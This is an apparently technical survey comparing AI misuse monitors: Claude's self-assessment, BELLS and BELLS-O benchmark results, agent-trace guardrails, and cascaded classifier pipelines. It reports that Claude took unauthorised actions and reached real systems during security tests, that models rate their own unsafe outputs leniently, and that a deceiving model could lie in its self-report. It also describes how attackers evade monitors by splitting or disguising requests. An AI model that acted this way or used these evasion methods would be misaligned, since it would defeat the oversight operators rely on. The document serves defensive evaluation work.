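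The measure is arguably too strict for a monitor that blocks. The content-framed judge scored only 17% largely because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. A block at that point would still have prevented the harm. Counting flags raised up to four messages before the window increased the scores of five configurations by 14 to 27 percentage points. The start of the window is also debatable. Claude Opus 5 labelled it for the split goals, and a model from a different family that relabelled 40 transcripts chose the same message in 27 of them.

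The timing scores are also too high because the researchers picked the best threshold for each judge on the test data. When they set the thresholds on separate data, the share of flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average for Gemma.

Early flags matter most when someone acts on them. In the phishing transcript from the first section, a reviewer who received a flag at message 14 would find an unsent draft and could reasonably clear it. If that clearance covers the rest of the session, including the agent's later decision to send the email, the pipeline misses a case that the judge had ranked correctly.

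### A model that judges its own conversation

Most of the compute a judge uses goes to reading the transcript. The watched model has already read it, and the software that runs the model stores the results in the KV cache. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reuses this cache. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

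The method adds under 2% extra computation, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article. Users don't see the assessment, and it isn't included in the later conversation.

Self-assessment relies on training as well as prompting. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first trained Claude on example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which worked from the full safety rules, and then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate reports. This training is part of why the instruction can be so short. It probably also means that a major policy change requires new training, although staff can add an exception to the instruction, such as one for authorised security research on a named system.

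At a 1% FPR, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, not recall in the strict sense. If the stronger classifier flagged 160 of the imagined service's 200 harmful conversations a day, self-assessment would flag about 125 of those. The other 40 don't enter the calculation, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62%, if it missed all of them, to 82%, if it caught them all. Any of the 40 it caught would also count as false positives.

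Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Such findings are better evidence than the 78% figure for the claim that self-assessment catches things the other monitors don't, though they don't give a miss rate.

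A 1% FPR would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day in the imagined service. To handle these, Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety staff. If each harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an account with 20 harmless conversations in a day would collect three or more flags only about 0.1% of the time. The true figure is higher because real errors are not independent. For example, a security firm may ask similar innocent questions all day.

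The method is much less effective at blocking in real time, where it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to the article, this is because a blocked attacker knows at once that something triggered the monitor and can try again.

Self-assessment also improves with model size. At a 1% false positive rate, recall rose from about 16% on the smallest of four models to 96% on the largest, presumably on an easier test than the one that produced the 78% figure. Self-assessment also extends to harms the model wasn't trained to assess, which is an advantage at the edge of a domain, where specialists do worst. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud cases.

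The main objection to self-assessment is that the judge is not independent. As O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, a user who has talked a model into helping with something harmful is then relying on the same model not to report it. Small moderation models understand less, but nobody has persuaded them of anything. The objection is weaker against a separate judge that reads the full transcript. That judge also sees the persuasive text, but it reads it as material to assess and has not already agreed to it.

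Experiments on a related bias give this worry some support. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to rate actions and varied only where each action appeared. It was either in a user's message in a new conversation (the baseline), in the model's own earlier turn, or in the same response as the rating. The models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own.

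In one test, the models wrote patches for real software problems and rated whether the patches were correct, which the researchers could check by running the software's tests. The AUROC was 0.99 when the rating came in a new conversation, 0.92 when it came in a follow-up turn and 0.89 when it came in the same response. The ratings rose most for the incorrect patches. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure patch that the model had written after a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was in its own earlier turn.

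Simply telling a model that it had written the text had little effect, and letting it reason for longer did not consistently help. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated. It was weak or absent for actions by other models or people, which developers often use to test monitors, so a self-monitor could pass its tests and do worse in use.

Self-assessment is used because it takes little extra compute when the conversation stays in place, with Claude's responses in Claude's own turns. But Khullar and colleagues found the bias in this same arrangement. Moving the transcript to a new conversation would avoid the bias but require processing the whole transcript again.

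It is unclear how much the bias affects Claude's self-assessments. The models in the experiments were older and had no special training for the task, whereas Anthropic trained Claude to match a stronger judge's assessments. Misuse monitoring also mainly concerns the user's request, while the experiments concerned the model's own mistakes. A direct test would have the same trained model assess each live conversation twice, once within that conversation and once in a new one, and compare the results.

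The case for self-assessment is weakest for deliberate misbehaviour. The method has recorded some instances of Claude taking actions users had not authorised, but a model that deceived its user could also lie in its report. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as one more layer alongside other monitors, and the evidence supports that role much better than it would support replacing them.

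### How a judge clears a harmful case

A judge that lacks the expert knowledge to recognise a harm will clear it, and may give a sensible-sounding reason. For example, a laboratory protocol could be dangerous because of one step that looks routine to anyone outside the field. A policy rule doesn't help if the judge can't tell that it applies. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, by the team behind the BELLS benchmark, argues that the ability to detect misuse comes with more powerful models. The rise from 16% to 96% with model size fits this view, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from expert knowledge rather than other abilities.

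As 凤凰网 notes, a stronger model used as a teacher will pass its blind spots on to Claude's self-assessment. If the test's answer key comes from the same teacher or a similar model, the test would count a problem that both Claude and the answer key miss as correctly cleared. A developer whose most capable model is the one being monitored has no stronger model to check it with, and would need human experts to write test cases in the fields that matter.

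A judge may also understand every message but fail to connect evidence scattered across them. Recall on split goals was 78% when the judge read only the latest message and 94% when it read the whole transcript, probably because a judge that reads one message at a time can't see a goal that emerges over ten. But access to the whole transcript is not always enough. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that unrelated harmless tasks between the harmful ones made the goal harder to recognise. Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that merely received more history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

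The evidence can also be spread over several agents. If one agent splits a harmful job into harmless-looking parts and gives them to five others, a judge assigned to any one of the five has nothing to flag. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the agent that hands out the work, since its transcript contains all the requests.

The relevant transcript in a large archive may never reach the model judging it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the open internet during security tests. The company used an agentic search, in which a model decides where to look, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts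 for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Leniency may extend beyond a model's own conversation to text that resembles its own. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models preferred their own writing, and work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), who found that models also favored the output of related models. Those studies mostly examined which of several answers a model prefers, so they don't establish that a judge will miss harm by a related agent. But they give developers reason to test for this by having judges from different families score the same transcripts for harm and checking the cases where only the related judge gives a low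 score.

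## Specialists and generalists tested on the same data

In 2025 researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, published one of the first independent comparisons of specialist and generalist monitors. They gave both kinds the same prompts in a benchmark called BELLS, and the generalists performed better. Its successor, BELLS-O, came out in 2026 with newer monitors and more tasks. This time the two kinds tied on content moderation, generalists did better on jailbreaks, and two specialists did best on prompt injection.

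### BELLS and the "bitter lesson"

BELLS sorts prompts by how harmful the request is and by whether the user asks directly or through a jailbreak. It has 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. The researchers asked six general models whether each prompt was harmful, without giving them a written policy, and ran five guardrails on the same prompts. They combined recall on direct requests ($r_d$), recall on jailbreaks ($r_j$) and the FPR on harmless direct requests ($f$) into one score:

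$$\text{BELLS score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_d + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - f)$$

A monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The other general models scored between 0.825 and 0.896, and the guardrails scored between 0.646 and 0.820.

Some guardrails reacted mainly to the form of a jailbreak. LLM Guard caught 80% of the harmful requests in jailbreak form but only 0.2% of the direct ones, and Prompt Guard caught 55% and 5%. (The paper's main table seems to have these two column headings the wrong way round, since the column headed "adversarial" matches the paper's separate rates for direct requests.)

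*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* concludes that general capability matters more for detecting misuse than handcrafted rules or specialised training. The title refers to an older argument in AI research that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built for one task.

The evidence was weaker than the ranking suggests. The best guardrail, NVIDIA's NeMo, was really a generalist, because it ran GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. The next best, Lakera Guard, scored 0.810. That was 0.015 below Mistral Large, the weakest general model, and the margin of error on each score was more than twice that gap. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard mainly look for jailbreaks and prompt injections, so it is not very surprising that they missed direct requests.

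Llama Guard 4 is a fairer test because Meta designed it for content moderation. It caught an average of about 63% of direct requests across the categories of harm, compared with 76% to 87% for the general models. But it did better on harmful requests for expert advice, catching 47%, while no general model caught more than 30%.

General models also often answered requests they had correctly classified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. A service could therefore gain some protection just by separately asking the same model whether a request is harmful.

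### A tie on content moderation

Waibl and colleagues, including the BELLS study's lead author, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. They did not run any system on every test. They tested 24 systems on harmful requests, 23 on harmful responses, and 19 on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

| Task | Test cases | Harmless cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,400 | 300 |
| Harmful responses | 1,300 | 300 |
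| Jailbreaks (four datasets) | 19,049 | 1,945 |
| Prompt injection (two datasets) | 2,228 | 1,766 |

The evaluation measured recall, false positive rate, delay and cost separately rather than combining them into a single score as BELLS had done, because the right balance between them depends on the service.

On content moderation, the leading systems caught about 93% to 96% of the harmful cases, and the differences between the leading specialists and generalists were not statistically significant. These are some of the results for harmful requests:

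| Monitor | Class | Recall | FPR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Specialist | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Ministral 3B | Generalist | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s |
| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialist | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Generalist | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 s |
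| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialist | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

Recall on harmful requests varied far more within each class than between the two. The median was 89.0% for the 15 specialists and 89.5% for the 9 generalists, but individual specialists ranged from 18% to 95% and generalists from 62% to 94%. A developer who knew only a monitor's class would know almost nothing about how much it catches. Even a setting can matter more than class, as the same Qwen3Guard model caught 82.3% in loose mode.

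The median specialist was five times faster than the median generalist, but part of that gap comes from the test setup, because the researchers ran many specialists on their own hardware and reached the generalists over a network. Among systems reached over a network, specialists were still about three times faster.

Cost depends more on how a developer runs the monitor. Qwen3Guard 8B cost $0.129 per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b at $0.064. Running it in large batches on a cheaper graphics processor reduced its cost to $0.004. For the imagined service with a million conversations a day, the daily cost would fall from $129 to $4, though real conversations are longer than the short requests in the test.

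The very low FPRs may understate how often the monitors would raise false alarms in use. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless requests could have a true FPR of up to 1.3%, which would mean about 13,000 false alarms a day in the imagined service. The researchers also left out borderline requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons, which they expect would raise the FPR of both classes.

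A system's average recall can also hide a weakness in one category. Waibl and colleagues counted a blind spot wherever a system's recall in a category was at least 20 percentage points below its overall recall. They found 30 blind spots, 23 of them in specialists, partly because they tested more specialists than generalists. Many of these were in categories such as academic dishonesty and manipulation, which safety taxonomies may cover less thoroughly than weapons. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 74% of harmful requests overall but only 38% of those involving manipulation. Among the generalists, GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% overall but only 67% of requests about self-harm.

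### Jailbreaks and what counts as harmless

The ranking changes on jailbreaks, but the specialists tested were also different. The researchers ran each specialist only on its main task, so this test used five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections and excluded Qwen3Guard and the other guard models that did well on content moderation.

| Monitor | Class | Jailbreaks: recall | FPR | Injection: recall | FPR |
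|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialist | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Specialist | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generalist | 86.9% | 15.6% | 68.6% | 3.8% |

The median false positive rate on jailbreaks was 50.4% for the specialists and 14.2% for the generalists. The harmless prompts in this test were ordinary requests placed inside a jailbreak, such as a cooking question surrounded by instructions to ignore all rules. The detectors mostly reacted to the surrounding text, which the researchers counted as a false alarm.

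Whether a developer should mind these "false alarms" is debatable. Few ordinary users put a cooking question inside a jailbreak, and someone who does may be testing the defences. If the monitored model reliably refuses direct harmful requests, a monitor that flags every jailbreak attempt could be quite useful, and most of the false alarms would do the service little harm.

This defence works better for some detectors than for others. Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of the plainly harmless requests in the content moderation test, which contained no jailbreaks. In the imagined service, that would be about 200,000 conversations a day. But PIGuard flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in the injection datasets, so its 58.5% on jailbreaks is probably a poor guide to how it would handle ordinary traffic.

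Relying on form also causes misses. On attacks that place a harmful request in an ordinary-looking context, PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 7%, while the median generalist caught about 90%. Almost all the monitors did poorly on one kind of disguise, with a median recall of 11.6% across all 19 systems. The two specialists that did best on it also flagged many harmless prompts in the same disguise.

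### Prompt injection and the wrong question

PIGuard, a specialist, caught 92.1% of prompt injections at a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no generalist caught more than 69.2%. Nearly all of the gap comes from one of the two datasets, where PIGuard caught 85% and the best generalist caught 50%. On the other dataset, PIGuard caught 99% and GPT-5.2 caught 96%.

The first dataset contains many injections whose instructions would do little harm. The researchers had asked the generalists whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. If an injected instruction tells a model to drop its task and write a poem, "not harmful" is a reasonable answer, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that prompting the generalists to look for injections might narrow the gap. Results on the Oxford benchmark in the previous section also depended on what the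 judge was asked.

The other three specialists did not beat the best generalists on injection either. LLM Guard caught about 63% of injections, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 60%. PIGuard and Lakera Guard are good evidence that a specialist can detect injections well, but not that specialists usually do.

### Do stronger generalists catch more?

Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models on jailbreaks and concluded that capability reduces false alarms but not misses. In five pairs the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks, which would be unexpected if general capability drove detection.

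However, a yes-or-no verdict depends both on how well a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones and on how readily it answers "harmful". A model that became more reluctant to answer "harmful" would have lower recall and a lower FPR even if its judgement hadn't changed. The sensitivity index $d'$, a measure from signal detection theory, roughly separates the two:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$$

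Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations. A monitor that guesses at random has a $d'$ of 0 however often it answers "harmful". The last column below lists the $d'$ calculated from the published rates.

| Newer or larger model | Compared with | Change in recall (points) | Change in FPR (points) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | −11.0 | 1.4 → 1.8 |
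| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 | 2.3 → 2.2 |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 | 1.2 → 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | −7.0 | −10.5 | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 | 1.8 → 2.0 |

By this measure, the newer or larger model is better in five of the six pairs, though only slightly for GPT-5 mini. Ministral 14B catches fewer attacks than the 3B version mainly because it answers "harmful" less readily. If it produced a score with an adjustable threshold, a developer could probably turn some of its advantage into higher recall. The calculation is rough because it assumes normal distributions and uses averages over quite different datasets. Still, it suggests that these results are weaker evidence against the bitter lesson than the researchers' summary implies.

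Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked many of the test prompts before Claude could give a verdict, and the researchers counted each block as a verdict of "harmful". Without those blocks, the false positive rate of Sonnet 4.6 would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%. The published figure therefore describes Claude combined with Anthropic's classifiers, which is what a customer gets but isn't a clean test of a generalist.

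### Agent traces

BELLS-O doesn't test agents. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 general models with 7 specialised guardrails on records of agents using tools. They took successful runs by five models on a public tool-use benchmark, then used code to insert one fault into each run and cut the record off at that point. For example, the agent might send a password to a weather service or call a tool that doesn't exist. There are about 90 records for each of 12 fault types, including prompt injections, privacy leaks, invented arguments and mismatched tool descriptions.

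According to the abstract, general models consistently outperformed the specialised guardrails, but the detailed results are less clear. When the monitors only had to classify records as safe or unsafe, nearly all did badly, with balanced accuracy between about 46% and 63%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless records that a monitor passes, so guessing gives 50%.

The two classes failed in opposite ways. Without a description of the risks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard passed 99% of the harmless records but caught only about 4% of the faulty ones, averaged over the 12 types. GPT-5 mini caught about 92% of the faulty records but also flagged 83% of the harmless ones.

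General models did much better when asked to choose among broad categories of risk than when asked for a yes or no. Qwen3-14B, for example, flagged about 86% of the harmless records in the yes-or-no version. With the categories, it flagged only 16% of them and still classified 83% of the faulty records correctly. Its balanced accuracy was 83.6%, the highest of any model on this version of the task, compared with 76.5% for Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family. Some guardrails couldn't be tested with the categories because they have a fixed list of harms or a fixed output format. That is a real limitation, but it also means that the general models' best results come from a test that excluded some of the guardrails.

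Some of the faults are also not harms in the usual sense. An unnecessary argument in a tool call is a mistake, but a guard model trained on hate speech and weapons isn't trained to flag it. The Llama-based guard caught every record of one fault type, 35% of another and less than 7% of each of the other ten, which is roughly what one would expect from a monitor working outside its taxonomy.

Chen and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with its skill at handling structured data, and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks. Tool calls look more like computer code than conversation, so a monitor has to parse them before it can judge them. Accuracy also improved in the later steps of long runs, when the monitors had seen more of the agent's behaviour. Yang (2026) likewise warns in *AgentTrust* that static guardrails miss context spread over several steps.

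Specialists trained on agent data do better. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter guard that judged single agent steps with 84.8% accuracy and whole runs with 83.0%. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a guard trained to judge tool calls. It was 80% to 87% accurate on three datasets when choosing among three safety ratings, and did better overall than GPT-4o and two small Qwen models. Both results suggest that the guardrails in TraceSafe did badly mostly because of their training data, but neither shows that a specialist would beat the strongest current generalists.

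Training on agent data can also be too narrow, leaving a monitor worse at a closely related task. *StepGuard* reports that another agent guard, AgentDoG, judged whole runs better than the general model it was built from, but judged single steps worse.

### Why the rankings differ

Much of the change between BELLS and BELLS-O comes from which specialists the researchers tested. The main specialists in 2025 were LLM Guard, LangKit, Prompt Guard and Lakera Guard. The 2026 test of content moderation added guard models such as Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and Granite Guardian, which caught over 90% of harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 did poorly in both benchmarks, catching about 63% of direct requests in the first and 70% in the second. These two figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompts were different, but they suggest that the newer benchmark wasn't much easier for specialists.

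Waibl and colleagues say that specialists keep up with generalists on content moderation but do worse on jailbreaks because moderation is a more stable task. Harmful requests in content moderation fall into familiar categories and use ordinary language, so past examples are a good guide to new ones. Jailbreaks disguise what the user is asking for, so a monitor has to work it out. This explanation is plausible, but their benchmark can't confirm it because the best guard models weren't tested on jailbreaks.

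The generalists' results also depend on the prompt. The researchers tried three prompts on four models: a minimal one asking only whether the text was harmful, a longer one with general instructions, and the longer one plus the benchmark's own list of harms. GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate with the minimal prompt and 86.1% with the longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% to 84.5%. Adding the list of harms to the longer prompt raised accuracy for two models, made no difference for Claude and lowered it for Mistral Large 3.

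The researchers then gave every generalist the same minimal prompt, which was fair in one sense but put Claude at a disadvantage. They also turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting to limit cost and delay. A developer would normally write a policy, test several prompts on its own data and perhaps allow more reasoning for difficult cases. The benchmark therefore compares generalists that had almost no preparation with specialists that had been trained for this kind of work.

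The origin of the test data can also favour one model. In an early run, Ministral 3B scored about 97%, far ahead of the others. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, and the researchers suspected that it had left a "fingerprint", a statistical pattern in its writing that a related model could recognise. After they had another model paraphrase those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, and no other monitor's score changed materially. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests were synthetic, so a three-point drop overall means a drop of about nine points on the paraphrased requests.

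A similar bias may remain for Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select the synthetic requests, and as a monitor it caught 77% of them but only 58% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-largest gap. The researchers can't rule out that Haiku chose requests that are easy for Claude models to catch. A developer who uses one model to write or select test cases should be cautious about a good score from a monitor in the same family.

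Whether these results support the bitter lesson depends on how it is read. If it means that a prompted general model will beat a specialist, BELLS-O contradicts it on content moderation, where specialists match the best generalists and answer faster. If it means only that a monitor needs broad language ability, the evidence fits it much better, because guard models such as Qwen3Guard are themselves language models with further training. The BELLS researchers used this broader sense when they described Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples, as in line with their lesson. But a win for either class would support the broader version, so it gives little help in choosing between specialists and generalists. Waibl and colleagues write that their results "refine rather than confirm" the lesson, which seems about right for the narrower version.

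### What the tests leave out

In both BELLS benchmarks, monitors judge each text on its own. Neither benchmark includes attacks that develop over several turns, although probes and judges have trouble with those. BELLS-O also leaves out attacks that a program optimises against a particular model, and attackers who change tactics after being blocked. TraceSafe covers agents, but each faulty record contains a single fault that its designers inserted, not a hidden task spread over many steps.

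None of the benchmarks here use live traffic. They also leave out the monitors that large AI companies run on their own models, because outsiders can't test those monitors separately.

Test results can go out of date without announcement. When Waibl and colleagues repeated their tests after about six months, Lakera Guard's false positive rate on ordinary requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the vendor had updated it. The share of harmful requests that GPT-5.2 caught had fallen by 4.3 percentage points, even though they had specified the same version of the model, and they could not identify the cause.

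Some generalists also fail to give a verdict. gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer to 19.7% of harmful and harmless requests combined, mostly because it refused to do the task. The researchers left these cases out of its recall and FPR, but a live service has to handle them somehow. If it lets them through, it misses any harmful requests among them.

The benchmarks' largest omission is that they score each monitor alone rather than in a pipeline. The paired results in BELLS-O hint at how a combination would perform. Qwen3Guard missed about 56 of the 1,100 harmful requests, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 of those. If both monitors read every request, together they would miss about 33. If Qwen3Guard came first and escalated only what it flagged, gpt-oss-120b would never receive those 23 requests, and the pipeline would miss at least 56.

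## Combining monitors in sequence, in parallel and by routing

A developer with two monitors can run them in sequence, as a cascade, or in parallel, with both reading every input. A developer with several narrow specialists can also use routing, in which a small model picks the specialist to read each input. The arrangement affects misses and false alarms as much as the monitors' quality does.

### What a second stage does

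In the imagined service, the specialist flags 180 of the day's 200 harmful conversations and 9,998 of the 999,800 harmless ones. Suppose a generalist judge then reads those 10,178 conversations, with 90% recall and a 2% FPR on that set. It flags 162 of the harmful conversations and about 200 of the harmless ones. Precision rises from 1.8% to 45%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. At five minutes per flag, reviewers need about 30 hours a day instead of 850.

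Both rates multiply because a conversation now has to set off both monitors:

$$r = r_1 r_2 = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%, \qquad f = f_1 f_2 = 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02\%$$

This is always true if the developer measures $r_2$ and $f_2$ on the conversations that the first stage passes on. If the developer instead tests the judge on ordinary traffic, it is true only if the two monitors' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by the first doesn't change how likely the second is to make one.

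The gain in precision is easier to follow in odds. A monitor's likelihood ratio, $\Lambda = r/f$, is the number of times more often it flags a harmful case than a harmless one. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged case is harmful by its own ratio:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \Lambda_1 \times \Lambda_2 = \frac{1}{4{,}999} \times 90 \times 45 \approx 0.81$$

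Odds of 0.81 to 1 correspond to a precision of 45%. A single monitor with 90% recall would need an FPR of about 0.02% to reach the same precision, one-fiftieth of the specialist's FPR.

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools for automated security testing, applies the same formula to software that checks whether an attack on a model has worked. It assumes that 5% of attempts succeed and that a simple pattern-matching check has 90% recall and a 30% FPR, which gives a precision of only 14%. Adding a judge with 85% recall and a 10% FPR raises precision to 57%. These results are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured.

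The judge never receives what the specialist missed, so even a perfect judge would leave recall at 90%. A judge can also miss harmful cases by giving no verdict, as gpt-oss-20b often did in BELLS-O. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT, a tool for attacking models in tests, recorded cases without a verdict as failed attacks. If the judge gave no verdict on 10% of the harmful conversations it received, and the imagined pipeline treated those as harmless, the pipeline would catch 146 instead of 162. Noumi and colleagues expect missing verdicts to be more common when an attack is working, because a provider's filter tends to cut the response off in those cases.

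### Running both monitors on everything

When the monitors run in parallel, the pipeline flags a conversation if either monitor flags it. It misses a harmful conversation only if both monitors miss it, so if their errors are independent, recall is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 99\%$. But either monitor can also raise a false alarm, so the combined FPR is $1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 = 2.98\%$.

| Arrangement | Conversations the judge reads | Harmful ones flagged | False alarms | Precision |
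|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 0 | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% |
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | 180 | 19,996 | 0.9% |
| Cascade | 10,178 | 162 | 200 | 45% |
| Parallel | 1,000,000 | 198 | 29,794 | 0.7% |

The parallel arrangement catches 36 more harmful conversations than the cascade. To find them, reviewers would have to read another 29,630 flags, or about 820 for each additional harmful conversation. The judge also reads about 98 times as many conversations as in the cascade.

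Running monitors in parallel therefore makes most sense when responding to a flag takes few resources, as with a check by another automated stage. Suppose the service runs two different specialists in parallel, each with 90% recall and a 1% FPR, and sends whatever either of them flags to the judge. If all three make independent errors, the pipeline catches 178 harmful conversations with about 400 false alarms. Recall rises from the cascade's 81% to 89%, precision falls from 45% to 31%, and the judge processes about 20,000 conversations instead of 10,000.

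### What shared errors do

The assumption of independence is optimistic. A specialist's false alarms come mostly from harmless conversations that look like attacks, and a judge may well flag the same ones.

Suppose the judge repeats a share $s$ of the specialist's false alarms and assesses the rest independently. Its FPR on what it receives is then $s + (1-s) \times 0.02$, and the results change quickly:

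| False alarms the judge repeats | False alarms remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 45% |
| 5% | 690 | 19% |
| 20% | 2,160 | 7% |
| 50% | 5,099 | 3% |
| All | 9,998 | 1.6% |

If the judge repeats just one in twenty of the specialist's false alarms, precision falls by more than half. In the last row, the judge makes the results slightly worse, because it removes no false alarms and loses 18 harmful conversations. Noumi and colleagues reach a similar result and say that the second stage's likelihood ratio falls to exactly 1, which would be true if the judge also copied the specialist's correct flags.

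Shared misses matter more for monitors in parallel, and the BELLS-O results at the end of the previous section give a rough idea of how common they are. gpt-oss-120b missed 6.5% of all the harmful requests, so if its errors were independent of Qwen3Guard's, it would have missed about 4 of the 56 requests that Qwen3Guard missed. It missed 33, about nine times the expected number, though BELLS-O may have labelled some of these requests too strictly. Together the two monitors would catch 97% of the harmful requests, compared with 99.7% if their errors were independent.

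A cascade catches more harmful conversations when the specialist and the judge agree on them. If the conversations the specialist catches are mostly the obvious ones, the judge might confirm 175 of the 180 instead of 162. To predict how a cascade will perform, a developer therefore needs to test the judge on cases the first stage has flagged and measure how many of the harmful ones it confirms and how many of the harmless ones it clears. The judge's scores on a general benchmark don't provide either number.

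Noumi and colleagues advise that the second stage should differ meaningfully from the first, such as by using a model from another provider or a different type of evidence. They describe two prompts given to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". This seems a little too strong, since changing the question from content to action made a large difference in the Oxford benchmark with the same model. But a reworded prompt doesn't necessarily provide an independent check.

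Attackers can also make the layers' errors less independent than they look in tests. Someone who keeps trying until an attack works selects for inputs that every layer misses, even if such inputs are rare in ordinary traffic. Multiplying the layers' miss rates therefore gives a reasonable estimate for careless misuse but underestimates how often a determined attacker gets through, so the best evidence about layered defences comes from people trying to break them.

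### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest used two specialist monitors in parallel, one reading the user's prompt and the other reading only the model's response. Attackers got past both by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model disguise its answer, so that neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful by itself.

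Running two monitors in parallel doesn't help if neither receives enough evidence. The researchers replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier", which first assesses the prompt, then reads the prompt and response together as the model writes. This took about 50% more compute, mainly because a larger classifier now had to read the response.

They next put a smaller exchange classifier in front. It costs about a third as much to run as the second-stage classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. They set its threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. It also flagged many harmless exchanges, but this was acceptable because a first-stage flag leads only to a second check, not a refusal. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

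The cost of such a cascade is easy to calculate. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $p$ of traffic goes on to the second, then the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2 = 0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$$

with the second stage's cost set to 1. The light first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, which matches the paper's figure of about 77%. It uses most of the compute because it reads everything. Passing on less traffic would therefore save little, since the cost can't fall below 0.33 even if the second stage never runs.

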